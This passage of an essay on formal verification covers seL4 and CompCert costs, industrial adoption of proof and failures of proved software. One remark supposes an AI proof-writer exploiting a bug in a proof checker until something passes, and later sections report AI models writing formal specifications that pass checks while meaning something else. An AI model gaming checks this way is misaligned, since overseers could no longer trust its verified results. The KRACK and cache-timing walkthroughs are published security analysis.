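CertiKOS needed less proof than seL4 per line of code, but twice as much per line of specification. Heiser uses a sorting function to explain why the specification matters more. If the specification requires only a list of the right length in increasing order, a function that ignores its input and returns 0, 1, 2 and so on would pass. If every number must also come from the input, the function could still turn 1, 0, 1 into 0, 0, 1. A full specification must also require each number to appear as often as it did in the input. The same sorting code can meet all three specifications, but the proof gets longer each time. A low ratio of proof to code may therefore mean that the team worked efficiently, or that it proved less.

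Some of the Sydney researchers later tried to reduce this effort by changing how programmers write code. *Provably Trustworthy Systems* (Klein, Andronick and colleagues, 2017) describes Cogent, a language whose compiler produces C code together with a proof that the C matches the original program. The researchers used it to write a file system, BilbyFs, and proved two of its main operations correct. This took about 0.69 person-months per 100 lines, against 1.65 for seL4. Because the BilbyFs proof was only partial, they put the saving more cautiously at a third to a half. Programmers could use loops and recursion only by calling separate C code. Most of the everyday tasks the researchers timed ran within 5% of the speed of a hand-written version, though one was 20% slower, and in rare cases an individual operation could be ten times slower.

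### What a million lines would cost

Proving 8,700 lines correct in 20 person-years works out to about 435 lines per person-year. At that rate, a million lines would take about 2,300 person-years, slightly more than Cyc took. Excluding the work on one-off tools lowers the total to about 1,260, and the team's forecast for a second kernel implies about 690.

A large AI company could afford this. Klein and colleagues put seL4's total cost at $362 per line, so a million lines would cost $362 million, roughly a third of what Microsoft invested in OpenAI in 2019. Time is a bigger obstacle. Even with two years, the longer lead that Amodei hopes for, a company would need 1,150 proof specialists to complete 2,300 person-years of work, and they would all have to work at once without getting in each other's way.

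These estimates assume that cost grows in proportion to size. *Empirical study towards a leading indicator for cost of formal software verification* (Matichuk, Murray and colleagues, 2015) found evidence that it grows faster. The study examined 15,018 lemmas (proved statements used as steps in larger proofs) from four parts of the seL4 proof and two other large projects. It measured the size of each statement by the number of distinct definitions needed to express it, including definitions used inside other definitions, and the size of its proof by the total lines needed to prove it, including any earlier lemmas from the same project that it relied on. Proof size grew roughly with the square of statement size.

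For the lemmas about seL4's abstract invariants, the fitted curve, where s is the size of the statement, is:

lines of proof ≈ 0.0433s² − 4.4s + 100

A statement that draws on 400 definitions would need about 5,300 lines of proof, and one that draws on 800 would need about 24,000. Matichuk's thesis gives an informal reason, which is that checking n properties against k lines of code takes about n × k lines of proof. Larger programs tend to have more of both, so doubling the program roughly quadruples the proof. Staples, Jeffery and colleagues had already found in *Productivity for proof engineering* (2014) that labour grows in proportion to lines of proof, so the labour should quadruple too.

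The study doesn't support applying the square law to whole systems. A million lines is about 115 times the size of seL4, so the law would give an absurd 115² times seL4's 20 person-years, or about 264,000 person-years.

The study's data points are single lemmas within a project, and many of them overlap, because a large lemma's total includes the smaller ones beneath it. They show how proofs grow inside one system but not how the cost of one system compares with another. The curves also differ between projects. When Blanchette and colleagues repeated the analysis on Isabelle's whole public archive of about 200 proof projects, only about 50 fitted a square law well. Most of those concerned software, which gives the original result some support, but among the best-fitting projects the number multiplying s² ranged from 0.07 to 21. The study's measure also doesn't count lines of code. Its better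 version leaves out definitions that the proof never uses, and nobody can know exactly which those are until the proof is finished.

The most important reason is that engineers can divide a large system into parts. If verifying a specification of size S takes effort proportional to S², then splitting it into k equal, independent parts reduces the effort to k × (S/k)², or S²/k. Dividing the million lines into 115 parts, each the size of seL4, brings 264,000 person-years down to 2,300. The proportional estimate is therefore equivalent to assuming that the program splits into 115 independent kernels and that joining them takes no effort. Heiser accepts the principle but points out that the parts' specifications will be longer in total than the whole system's, and that somebody must prove that the parts work together.

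seL4 itself can't be split up much, because almost everything in it is connected to everything else. Heiser defines a microkernel as what remains "when you pull all the easy bits out of the kernel". Ordinary software may therefore be easier to verify, line for line. A team may also be able to leave most of a system unproved. In one experimental helicopter, seL4 kept unverified software, including a full copy of Linux, away from the critical parts. When hostile testers took complete control of that Linux system, they still couldn't break out of it. The million-line figure therefore applies only if all million lines need proof, and designers of safe systems have good reason to make sure that they don't.

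### The cost of change

A finished proof applies to one version of a program and one specification. When either changes, somebody has to repair every part of the proof that relied on the old version. The seL4 team runs its whole proof through the checker after each change to find the parts that no longer hold. The effort of repair depended much more on how many invariants the change affected than on how many lines had changed.

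| Change to seL4 | Work on the code | Work on the proof |
|---|---|---|
| Small local speed-up | about 1 day | 2–3 days |
| New request that combines existing ones | 1 day | under a week |
| Interrupts, page tables and separate address spaces | several person-months | 1.5–2 person-years |
| Single-use permissions to reply to a message | under 5% of the code | about 1 person-year |

Adding reply permissions took more proof effort for its size than any other change. The earlier proof relied on the kernel creating and deleting capabilities only under controlled conditions, but the kernel had to create and delete the new ones while sending a message. Some facts that the proof needed were false then, so the team had to change old invariants and prove them again for the whole kernel. This took 17% as much effort as the original proof.

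New requirements can be just as disruptive. When the team set out to prove that seL4 keeps secrets, it found that the abstract specification left too many choices open, and a program might learn something from which one the kernel made. Removing those choices and repairing the existing proofs took 18.5 person-months, nearly as much work as the new secrecy proofs, which took 20.4.

These costs affected what the team chose to build. By 2014 the team had an unverified version that sent messages in 188 cycles instead of 227. But further proof work brought diminishing returns, and the team didn't expect to verify every such improvement. A developer on the seL4 mailing list wrote that requests for new verified features outside the team's plans had to come with funding, and called predicting the cost of re-proof "a bit of a black art". But the team no longer had to correct coding errors in the verified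 part, and such corrections are a large share of maintenance for most software.

An AI developer that replaced its design every few months would find this hard to manage. It could update its proofs after small improvements, but verifying a new idea that affected the whole system might take longer than the system stayed in use. The problem would be smaller if the proof covered a simple controller or checker that stayed the same while the AI model around it changed.

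### Cheaper than certification, dearer than ordinary software

For some buyers, proof may actually save money. Governments use an international scheme called the Common Criteria to assess the security of products, with levels that run up to EAL7. According to Klein and colleagues, the industry's rule of thumb for the second-highest level, EAL6, is $1,000 per line. seL4 cost $362 per line, including the design, the code and the one-off tools, and the team expected a second kernel to cost $127. It also got stronger evidence for the money, because even EAL7 doesn't require a formal link between the design and the code. (The 2009 paper gives the EAL6 figure as $10,000 per line, or $87 million for a kernel of this size, but the team later corrected this as a typing error.)

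The seL4 team made this comparison by setting its own labour costs against a rule of thumb, so the exact saving is uncertain. But the gap is wide enough that proof could plausibly compete with the most demanding forms of conventional assurance.

Klein and colleagues, in a 2017 paper, describe verified software as about five times as expensive as good conventional engineering. As an alignment tax, that would be an extra 400%, whereas Leike estimated 5 to 20% for InstructGPT. A standard estimating tool put the cost of building a kernel like seL4 without any special assurance at four person-years, and the seL4 team's forecast for a second kernel would reduce the extra cost of proof to about 100%. Whether a developer would see proof as a saving or a burden depends on how much assurance it already has to provide.

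## Where proved software was adopted and where testing sufficed

Railway suppliers already had to convince safety authorities that their software would keep trains apart, and proof replaced part of that work. They started using proof in the 1990s and still use it. Aircraft makers, chip designers, browser developers and Amazon also adopted it, each for a limited part of what they build. Almost everyone else relied on testing, and most of their software worked well enough to sell.

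### Where companies use proof

Paris opened Metro line 14, which has no drivers, in October 1998. Its suppliers wrote the safety-critical software with the B method. Engineers using B prove that each more detailed description of a program respects the one before, as the seL4 team later did. A tool then translates the last description into ordinary code. According to *Applying a Formal Method in Industry* (2020), the software took more than 110,000 lines of B, which became 86,000 lines of the programming language Ada. Nobody has found a bug in that software, in testing or in service, since the engineers completed the proof. Practitioners of the method wrote this account, but a serious fault in a driverless metro would be hard to hide.

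*Programming in B* (Leuschel, 2024) reports that Siemens adapted the product for other cities and recently for Paris line 4. About 100 metro lines use an Alstom system whose code also comes from B. *Software is Infrastructure* (Bernardi, Francalanza et al., 2025) adds that a European railway standard, EN 50128, recommends formal methods (mathematical techniques for specifying and checking systems) for the most critical functions. It also cites a European project's forecast that formal methods would save about five times their cost.

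In 2003, researchers used an automatic tool called Astrée to prove that the Airbus A340's main flight-control program, which had 132,000 lines of C, could never fail in certain ways, such as dividing by zero. That is much weaker than proving that the program flies the aircraft correctly, but nobody had to write the proof by hand. Since 2011, certification rules have let manufacturers submit proofs in place of some tests. Airbus has also used CompCert, the verified compiler, which according to Bernardi and colleagues improved the worst-case running time of some of its software by 12%. A proved compiler lets aircraft makers use optimisations that they often avoid because they can't otherwise be sure that the faster code still does what the programmer wrote.

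In 1994 users discovered that Intel's Pentium processor got some divisions slightly wrong because a lookup table inside it lacked five entries. Intel set aside $475 million, mostly to replace the flawed chips, which it could not patch. It then invested heavily in proving its arithmetic circuits correct, and for the Core i7 of 2008 its engineers relied mainly on proof, instead of conventional testing, for the part of the chip that carries out calculations. Proof is now routine in the chip industry. Donaldson (2026), a computer scientist at Imperial College London, describes commercial tools that check whether a circuit matches a higher-level description, and says companies trust them enough to rely on them when approving designs for manufacture.

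Mozilla, Google and the developers of the programming language Python adopted proved code for cryptography. In November 2017 Mozilla released a version of Firefox that used a routine from HACL\*, a library of verified cryptographic code, to help it agree on secret keys with websites. Soon afterwards Google added verified arithmetic code from another project to Chrome. In 2025 Python's developers finished replacing the language's built-in hash functions, which compute short fingerprints of data, with code from HACL\*. The verified code is a small part of these very large programs. Chrome has about 50 million lines of code, nearly all of them unproved.

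Amazon's cloud business, AWS, began by checking designs instead of code. From 2011 its engineers described some systems in a language called TLA+ and had a program explore every sequence of events in a small model. In the database DynamoDB, this exposed a bug that took at least 35 steps to trigger and had "passed unnoticed through extensive design reviews, code reviews, and testing". In 2024, after four years' work, AWS replaced the program that decides whether to allow each customer request, about a billion a second, with one that its engineers had proved correct against a specification. But Donaldson notes that the proofs were fragile. Small and apparently unrelated edits could stop the automatic solver from finding a proof it had found before, which delayed releases as the code grew.

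### What the adopters had in common

The railway industry has proved large programs as well as small ones. *Interfacing Automatic Proof Agents in Atelier B* (2017) describes a real train controller whose critical parts came to 300,000 lines of Ada, about 35 times the size of seL4, with 160,000 statements to prove. Simplicity and stability seem to matter more than size. The B method suits software that does one thing at a time, so tools can prove most of the statements automatically. In one case they proved 83% of 23,000. The rules for keeping trains apart also change slowly, so suppliers can reuse a proved design for decades.

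The adopters also had specifications that people already agreed on. Two trains must not occupy the same section of track, a division has one right answer, and official standards define each cryptographic function. AWS had an older program whose behaviour the new one had to match. In every field a failure could do serious damage, and a company could spread the cost of proof over many metro lines, chips or users.

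Demand for strong evidence from regulators or buyers helps explain why proof was used for trains and aircraft, but nobody forced Intel, Mozilla or AWS to use it. Intel had paid for its own mistake, and AWS would lose customers if its access controls failed. So a maker doesn't need outside demand to adopt proof when it bears enough of the cost of failure itself.

The compression library zlib is a good test of these conditions. It has about 55,000 lines of code and changes little, and its data format has had a published standard since 1996. The Linux kernel and a great many devices use it, so a serious flaw could do widespread damage. Yet its maintainers went three decades without verifying it. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?*, an essay that lists zlib among the best candidates for proof, suggests that this is because the library is free. Everybody who uses it would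 benefit from a proof, but the cost would fall mainly on its maintainers, and no single user has enough reason to pay.

OpenSSL is the most popular library for TLS, the protocol that protects web connections. Researchers spent ten years building a verified alternative, miTLS, but few people adopted it, even though the proof had already been paid for. Programs have to call miTLS differently from OpenSSL, so their developers would have had to rewrite them. Mozilla, however, could put a HACL\* routine behind an existing interface, so nobody using Firefox had to change anything, although Mozilla's developers objected to the style of the generated code. The list of conditions should therefore also include somebody who gains enough from the proof to pay for it, and a way to install the result without rebuilding everything around it.

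Leading AI models have many users and their failures could be very damaging, but their developers replace them often and nobody has agreed on a specification for their behaviour. The software that runs them is a much better candidate for proof. With ARIA's funding, Donaldson and colleagues are trying to prove that a fast program for serving a language model computes exactly the function that the model's parameters define. That specification is clear because it doesn't cover whether the model's answers are true or safe.

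### The prediction that proof would fail

De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979), in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*, predicted that hardly any of this would happen. They argued that formal proofs could not give people the confidence in programs that ordinary proofs give them in theorems. Mathematicians come to believe a theorem after colleagues have read the proof, doubted it, restated it in their own terms and used the result elsewhere. Even then they make mistakes. Alfred Kempe's 1879 proof that four colours are enough for any map stood for eleven years before Percy Heawood found the flaw. But other mathematicians find such flaws because they want to read proofs. De Millo, Lipton and Perlis thought nobody would want to read the verification of a program, which consists of pages of long but shallow deductions, so people could only take it on faith.

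Two of their objections apply even if a machine reads the proofs. One is the specification gap: nobody can prove that a formal specification captures what people informally want. The other is that the specifications of working software are long, peculiar and always changing. Their example was the payroll of the French National Railroad, which had more than 3,000 pay rates. They also feared that engineers who trusted a verified program would remove its safeguards, so that any failure would be massive. They thought programmers should stop pursuing perfection and aim for reliability, as bridge builders do.

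Some practitioners were relieved by the paper's argument. Pomerantz, a manager in business computing, thanked the journal in *Letter to the Editor* (1979) for explaining why he should not look for proofs of his company's programs. The computer scientist Leslie Lamport published a rebuttal, also titled *Letter to the Editor* (1979), and later complained that the paper had compared sensible engineering with a version of verification that only its most naive supporters believed in.

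Asperti, Geuvers and Natarajan (2009), in *Social processes, program verification and all that*, answer the objection about reading with a comparison first made in 1979. Nobody reads the machine code a compiler produces, because people trust the compiler, and they can trust a proof checker in the same way. This has largely proved true. De Millo and his co-authors expected that for any real program the verifier's message would "never read 'VERIFIED'", but line 14 and seL4 both refute that. Their other objections have held up better. The seL4 team found that small changes could require a lot of new proof, and the successful adopters chose tasks with specifications quite unlike that of a railway payroll.

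*The Industrialization of Noise* (DeMillo and Lipton, 2026) renews the argument against AI-written mathematics. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts, 162 of them with proofs checked in Lean. DeMillo and Lipton object that a checked proof nobody can read shows only that a result was verified, and leaves out the ideas that mathematicians would use elsewhere. That may be a loss to mathematics, but passengers on a driverless train only need its software to be verified. An AI developer might need either the verification or the ideas. An unreadable proof could still guarantee a limit on what a system does, but it wouldn't give people the understanding of how AI works that MIRI was looking for.

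People still have to read the specification. Kallel and El Louadi (2026) found in *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity* that the formal statements a person needed to check made up only 0.26% of the text of an earlier OpenAI release of ten results. But those statements included 218 definitions written specially for the release, and very few people know both the mathematics and Lean well enough to judge whether such definitions mean what they should. Kallel and El Louadi conclude that easier checking moves the burden onto those few readers.

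### How software became reliable anyway

Tony Hoare published some of the basic rules for proving programs correct in 1969, and later tried to explain why software worked well without them in *How Did Software Get So Reliable Without Proof?* (Hoare, 1996). Professionally written programs reached customers with between one and ten errors per thousand lines, so in the 1970s it was reasonable to expect very large systems to be unusable. By 1996, however, telephone exchanges were running on tens of millions of lines of code and receiving thousands of updates a year. The sociologist Donald MacKenzie had examined several thousand deaths attributed to dependence on computers and found that software errors explained only about ten.

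Hoare answered that programmers had adopted the habits of other engineers. Designers had to defend their work before experienced colleagues at each stage. Testers treated a failure as evidence of a fault in the methods or people that produced the code, and good teams corrected that fault as well as the code. Programmers also over-engineered by rechecking for errors that other code should already have caught, ignoring implausible messages, and making the whole system quick to restart. In some systems, programs that regularly looked for corrupted records and reset them lengthened the average time between crashes from hours to months.

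Debugging also works better than it should, because people use software in highly repetitive ways. Early tests and early customers soon find the errors on well-used paths, and the remaining errors hardly ever matter. Hoare gave a rough calculation. Suppose users of a mature system report 100 new errors a year, each so obscure that it would recur only once in 5,000 years. If the system contains N such errors, then:

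N / 5,000 ≈ 100 a year, so N ≈ 500,000

At 100 corrections a year, removing a fifth of the 500,000 errors would take a thousand years, even if no correction introduced a new error. Hoare concluded that, beyond a certain point, both supplier and customer are better off leaving such errors alone. Removing all 500,000 by proof would be expensive, and few customers would notice the difference.

The calculation assumes that people will keep using the system in much the same way. A new version brings the error rate back up, as Hoare acknowledged, and an attacker deliberately looks for the rare paths. Hoare wrote in *Retrospective* (2009) that hackers had made the software industry interested in verification, which fatal accidents never did, because they exploited weaknesses that no reasonable testing could remove. The blog post *How did software get so reliable without proof?* (2020) criticizes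 the 1996 paper for mentioning operators only as a source of error, although they do much to keep these systems running.

Testing has also improved. Donaldson worked mainly on formal methods for twelve years, then turned to fuzzing, which means running a program on huge numbers of randomly generated inputs. One of his group's tools found more than 50 bugs in compilers for graphics chips. Another found bugs in every combination of chip and driver the group tried, and Google bought the company built around that tool in 2018. Fuzzing works on programs with millions of lines, though it can't show that no bugs remain. A tester needs only some way to recognise a wrong result.

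Companies that train AI before they understand it depend on much the same review, testing, monitoring and corrections after release. Hoare's account gives good reason to expect those methods to work for common uses, where failures are visible and people can recover from them. It gives much less reason to expect them to work against attackers, in unfamiliar situations or when nobody can undo a failure.

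### The forms of proof that did spread

Hoare thought theory had been of some use. Almost every programmer now relies on ideas that came out of research on proof, and many run automatic proofs every day without thinking of them as proofs. In a blog post named after Hoare's paper, *How Did Software Get So Reliable Without Proof?*, the computer scientist John Regehr found that full correctness proofs had not become a mainstream way to improve software, but lighter formal methods were widely used.

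| Method | What people have to do | What it guarantees | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type checking | Declare what kind of value each variable holds | No operation receives the wrong kind of value | The program calculates the wrong answer |
| Memory-safe language | Follow the language's rules for using memory | The program never touches memory it shouldn't, apart from code marked as exempt | The program does the wrong thing with the right memory |
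| Automatic check of an access policy | Choose a question, such as whether outsiders can read a file | The answer holds for every possible request | People asked the wrong question |
| Full proof, as for seL4 | Write a specification, the invariants and the proof | The program does only what the specification allows | The specification or another part of the trusted base is wrong |

A type checker accepts `(low + high) / 2`, the faulty midpoint line that Bloch put into Java, because both variables and the result are integers. In C, which isn't memory-safe, the negative midpoint can make the program read an unrelated part of memory, with unpredictable results. Java is memory-safe, so the program stops with an error. Only a proof against the full specification would have found the mistake before anybody ran the code.

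Stopping with an error is still a great improvement for security. According to *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?*, faults in how programs use memory account for about 70% of all security vulnerabilities. The Rust language prevents most of these faults by giving each piece of memory a single owner and restricting which other parts of the program can use it and when. Researchers have proved that the core rules work, but not that the compiler applies them correctly. Google reported that memory faults fell from 76% of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019 to under 20% in 2025, as its programmers wrote more new code in Rust and other memory-safe languages.

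Access policies determine who may do what with a company's files and machines. An AWS tool translates a customer's policy into a logical formula, and a solver then either finds a request from outside the company that the policy allows or proves that none exists. No person has to write the proof, because policies are simple programs without loops. Customers don't have to write a specification either, because AWS has already written one that works for all of them.

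Rust and the policy checker became popular for similar reasons. Specialists state one useful property and build a checker for it that millions of people can use without knowing how to prove anything. A full proof needs a new specification for each program and somebody who can complete the proof when the tools can't. Nobody has yet found a property of an AI system's behaviour that is as easy to state as memory safety and would rule out as large a share of the harm.

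Some methods fall between proof and testing. Engineers at the medical company Philips described parts of an X-ray system as tables of states and transitions, and a tool checked the tables for faults such as deadlock and generated the code. Bernardi and colleagues report that this code had a quarter as many defects per line as handwritten code, and that productivity was three times as high. The comparison was between different components, so some of the gap may reflect how hard each one was. Asperti and colleagues describe languages whose types can express anything from simple facts up to a complete specification, so programmers can gain certainty gradually. Most programmers have used types only for the simple facts.

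### What low adoption proves

One explanation is that full proof is rarely worth what it costs. Companies have known about it for decades and would have strong reasons to buy it if it saved them money. Proof also prevents only some kinds of failure. In 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $440 million in 45 minutes after a faulty update left old code running on one of its eight servers. Knight bore the loss itself, and another company eventually acquired it. A proof about the new code would not have helped, because the failure came from the old code.

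The other explanation is that the companies choosing how to build software don't pay for most of its failures. Hoare's *Retrospective* cites a US government estimate that programming errors cost the world economy tens of billions of dollars a year, mostly through small losses to users. The courts seemed unlikely to shift that cost to the companies, because a company could always defend itself by showing that it had followed normal practice. Hoare had long expected that some fatal accident would persuade managers to consider proof. When a software fault destroyed the first Ariane 5 rocket in 1996, the managers first responded with more testing. Hoare thought that reasonable, since a test that ran the faulty code would have exposed the fault.

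Practical obstacles also explain some of the gap. Experts cited in *Applying Formal Methods Tools to an Electronic Warfare Codebase (Experience report)* (2026) blamed engineers' lack of training, academic tools that nobody maintains professionally, and a steep learning curve. *Toward Practical Deductive Verification* (2025) also points to lack of expertise and slow or hard-to-use tools. These obstacles reflect the current state of the tools and could shrink.

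For most ordinary programs, Hoare was probably right that testing and quick repair give customers nearly everything they would pay for. The case of zlib suggests that some valuable proofs also went unwritten because nobody would have received enough of the benefit to justify the work. So low adoption of proved software is weak evidence about how much safety a proof would provide.

The history of software is better evidence about what companies will do voluntarily, which is what the argument against understanding-first development depends on. Intel turned to proof after a failure that cost it $475 million. An AI company would similarly lose money from many ordinary failures, through lost customers or lawsuits, but most of the damage from a catastrophe would fall on other people. Unless a law or a powerful buyer changes that, the history of software gives little reason to expect AI companies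 to pay for proof against the failures that worry alignment researchers most.

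## How software that was proved correct has failed

Jon Bentley's binary search failed because its proof assumed integers of unlimited size. In most later failures of proved software, the proof was also sound but relied on something faulty: the specification, the model of the machine, the unproved code around the proved part, or the tools that checked the proof. An AI developer who wanted a guarantee would have to rely on all four, so it matters how each fails and how easily engineers can repair it.

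### Unproved code around the proof

In a distributed system, several computers keep copies of the same data and have to agree on its contents even when some crash or messages go missing. Programmers often make mistakes in the protocol, the rules for reaching agreement. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) examined IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three research prototypes whose developers had proved them correct.

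Researchers read the code and specifications of three systems that had been proved correct, looking for assumptions that might be false. They also ran the systems with a tool that duplicated and reordered messages, cut disk writes short and returned spurious errors. When they found a bug in one system, they looked for it in the other two, and they checked all three for bugs already found in unproved systems. They found 16 bugs, but none were in a protocol, although they spent more than eight months looking for protocol bugs.

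| Where the bug was | IronFleet | Verdi | Chapar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unproved code around the proved part | 0 | 8 | 3 |
| Specification | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Proof tools | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Proved protocol | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Most of the bugs were in a thin layer of ordinary code that connects the proved part to the network and the disk. Verdi's layer used spaces and line breaks to separate commands but didn't check for them in user input, so a user could hide a second command inside the first and the server would run both. Verdi also erased its saved copy of the data before it had safely written the new one, so a crash between the two steps lost the saved data. Both are everyday programming mistakes. IronFleet, which left the least code unproved, had no bugs of this kind.

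For comparison, the researchers sampled 555 bug reports from one year for four widely used systems that nobody had proved correct. Twelve of the bugs were in protocols, with at least one in each system, so proof seems to have removed a kind of error that survives in mature products. But far more of the bugs were in data storage (230) and management tools (160), and the proved prototypes lacked many such features. Proving only the protocols would have left about 98% of the reported bugs in place, though protocol bugs can be among the worst.

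Fonseca and colleagues warn against comparing the total number of bugs in prototypes and products. In a post to a system safety mailing list, *Empirical Study on the Correctness of, Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Jones (2017) also objected to the protocol comparison. Jones thought a fair test would give proof and other methods the same resources and see which produced the most reliable software. That seems right, but we can't learn the result of such a test from Fonseca and colleagues' study.

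Proving a design without proving the code leaves an even larger gap. Raft, the protocol that Verdi uses, has a formal specification, but most programmers who implement Raft write ordinary code and never prove that it matches the specification. *Finding bugs in Raft implementations*, published by Antithesis, a company that sells testing, describes bugs in such programs and notes that the specification covers only the core of the protocol. It also suggests that there would have been many more bugs if programmers had started without a specification.

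Tests of C compilers had similar results. For *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011), Yang, Chen and colleagues built Csmith, a tool that writes random C programs, each with only one correct result. They compiled each program with several compilers, ran the compiled versions and compared the outputs. If the outputs differed, at least one compiler was wrong. Over three years they reported more than 325 bugs. Every compiler they tested sometimes crashed and sometimes produced a faulty program without warning.

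The compiler-testing tool Csmith also found bugs in CompCert, the verified compiler. Six were in the front end, which reads the C program and had not been fully proved. In one case CompCert treated −1 as greater than 1 because the front end handled signed and unsigned numbers incorrectly. Csmith found no such bugs in the proved part of CompCert that rearranges programs to make them faster, though it found some in that part of every other compiler. CompCert's main developer then extended the proof to cover the number conversions that had gone wrong. After about six years of processor time, Csmith had found no case where the new version produced wrong code.

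Testing eventually brought GCC, a popular compiler that has not been proved correct, close to CompCert's standard. In two later runs of a million random programs each, CompCert made no mistakes and GCC made one. As Donaldson notes, the number of bugs that random testing finds depends partly on how many earlier testing has already removed. GCC's developers had spent years fixing the bugs that Csmith found, while CompCert's optimiser had passed without such fixes.

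### The tools that check proofs

IronFleet's proof tools could approve any program. The package included the wrong libraries for its automatic solver, so the solver crashed on startup. A separate program was supposed to read the verifier's report and stop if anything had failed. It read only the first message, which listed no errors, and missed the second, which described the crash. It then reported success, even for a program containing a plainly false statement. Another bug caused the tools to report that files had passed when a user interrupted the verifier halfway.

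Neither fault was in the part of the software that does the reasoning. The first is easy to guard against by regularly giving the tools something false and checking that they reject it. Fonseca and colleagues built tests of this sort, which caught the first fault but not the one that appeared when a user interrupted the verifier. Faults in proof tools would be more worrying if an AI wrote the proofs. An honest programmer would come across a fault only by accident, but an AI that kept trying until something passed might find it and rely on it.

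### The model of the machine

The other bug Csmith found in CompCert was very similar to Bentley's mistake. On PowerPC processors, one instruction has room for a number between −32,768 and 32,767, but CompCert's mathematical model of the processor left out that limit, so the compiler produced an instruction containing −44,432. The next tool in the chain rejected it. Verdi had a similar fault in a function that a tool had generated from proved code. The function ran out of memory when a server fell more than 500,000 requests behind, because the proof did not cover memory use.

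Engineers can repair such models by adding the missing limit. seL4's model left out time altogether. The seL4 team had proved that the kernel can stop one program from learning another's secrets, but the proof considered only places where programs store information. A program can also learn secrets from how long operations take. *Where are we with Time Protection?* (Sison, 2026) illustrates the basic leak.

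1. Two programs share a cache, a small, fast memory that holds recently used data. The spying program fills the cache with its own data.
2. The other program runs. The data it uses pushes some of the spy's data out.
3. The spy runs again and times how long it takes to read its own data. The slow reads show which parts of the cache the other program used.

If the memory addresses the other program uses depend on a secret, the spy learns something about it. Spectre, a family of attacks published in 2018, made such leaks much more dangerous. Processors save time by guessing what a program will do next and starting on it early. When the guess is wrong, the processor throws away the results, but the changes to the cache remain. An attacker can steer the guesses so that the processor briefly handles a secret in a way it wouldn't if it ran the program correctly, then recover the secret by timing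 memory accesses to see what is in the cache.

seL4's proofs do not cover timing leaks, so Spectre did not refute any theorem about seL4. *Can We Prove Time Protection?* (2019) says that seL4's verification "has no concept of time", and the developers had said in 2013 that they were leaving out the detailed timing of the hardware. The secrecy proof also assumes that the hardware model includes every channel through which information can flow. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* says of this assumption, "We know this not to be the case." Anybody who read the assumptions knew about this weakness years before Spectre, but a customer who had heard only that seL4 provably keeps secrets would have misunderstood what they were buying.

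Repairing the model has been slow. *Proving the Absence of Microarchitectural Timing Channels* (2023) describes an experimental version of seL4, built in 2019, that gives groups of programs their own copies of the kernel and takes steps against timing leaks before switching between copies. The design is meant to clear or divide up any part of the processor that programs share, but some recent processors don't let the operating system clear enough. The proof therefore needs a new contract between hardware and software, in which chip makers promise to provide the necessary controls.

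Trustworthy Systems' *Time Protection* says that a task group is considering an addition to RISC-V, an open standard for processor designs, and that partners will verify a circuit for the addition. Sison (2026) still describes the proof as work in progress that relies entirely on the new contract. The seL4 team could not close this gap with more proofs because part of the repair depended on another industry.

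### The specification

The best-known failure of a proved specification affected almost every Wi-Fi device. Under WPA2, the standard that protected most Wi-Fi networks, a device and a router first agree on a secret key, in a step called the handshake, and then use that key to encrypt each packet of data. Researchers had good proofs about both steps.

The encryption combines each packet P with a stream of random-looking bits S, which depends on the key k and on a packet number n that goes up by one each time:

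C = P ⊕ S(k, n)

The symbol ⊕ means that each bit of P flips wherever S has a 1. Suppose two packets, P₁ and P₂, use the same key and the same number. The two streams are then identical and cancel out:

C₁ ⊕ C₂ = P₁ ⊕ P₂

If two packets are encrypted with the same key and packet number, anyone who can guess one packet can work out the other. The proofs that the encryption was secure therefore assumed that this would never happen.

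In 2017 Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens of KU Leuven showed how to make the numbers repeat. They called the attack KRACK, short for key reinstallation attack.

1. The device and the router exchange random numbers in the first two messages of the handshake, and both calculate the same key.
2. The router sends message 3. The device installs the key, sets its packet number to zero and replies with message 4.
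3. An attacker between them blocks message 4. The router assumes that message 3 got lost and sends it again.
4. The device, which may already have sent some encrypted data, receives message 3 a second time. It installs the same key again and sets the packet number back to zero.
5. The device's next packets reuse the old numbers with the old key, and the attacker can start to decrypt them.

In 2005 researchers proved that the handshake produces a secret key even if an attacker tampers with the messages. KRACK does not contradict this proof, since the attacker never learns the key. In *Falling through the KRACKs* (2017), the cryptographer Matthew Green explains that people had studied the handshake and the encryption separately, but apparently nobody had looked closely at how they worked together. The handshake proof didn't cover when a device should install the key, and the encryption proofs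 assumed that packet numbers never went back to zero.

*A Formal Analysis of IEEE 802.11's WPA2* (Cremers, Kiesl and Medinger, 2020) calls the 2005 proofs "proof sketches", so the handshake never had a machine-checked proof like seL4's. Machine checking would not have caught the flaw, however, because a checker would have accepted the theorem about the handshake as true. Vanhoef found the flaw while rereading code, when he wondered what would happen if the function that installs the key ran twice.

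The first repairs rested on informal arguments, and in 2018 Vanhoef and Piessens bypassed the repairs. Cremers and colleagues then built the first model of WPA2 detailed enough to include key installation, repeated messages and the power-saving sleep mode. Their proof tool found KRACK in the model without the repairs, and they proved that the design with the latest repairs kept its keys secret. The work took about 12 person-months, which is very little for such a widely used standard. The proof covers only the design, so the code on a particular phone may still be wrong.

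A specification can also be too weak even when the program works correctly. IronFleet's servers keep a record of past requests, so if the network delivers an "add one" message twice, they act on it only once. Fonseca and colleagues disabled this safeguard by changing seven lines of code, and the program still passed verification because the specification had never required the safeguard. seL4 has a milder version of the problem. According to Sison, its team hasn't proved quite what programmers would expect from reading the manual.

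AI-written proofs have made weak specifications easier to produce. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) describes a test of Kimina, a model trained to translate ordinary mathematics into Lean. The testers gave it a deliberately false step, which said that if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51. (The right answer is 5 × 9 = 45.) Kimina's translation declared x to be a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, and in logic anything follows from an impossible assumption, so the false statement became a theorem that Lean would accept.

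In another reported test, researchers asked Claude for a formal model of Etcd, a widely used system based on Raft. Claude returned more or less the specification from the original Raft paper, which passed every check but had little to do with Etcd's own code. In the same project, leading AI models scored nearly 100% for writing formal models in the correct form, but only about 46% for matching what the code did. In a test on graduate-level mathematics, 89.5% of an AI agent's Lean statements compiled but only 60.5% were faithful to the original, so about a third of those that compiled meant something else.

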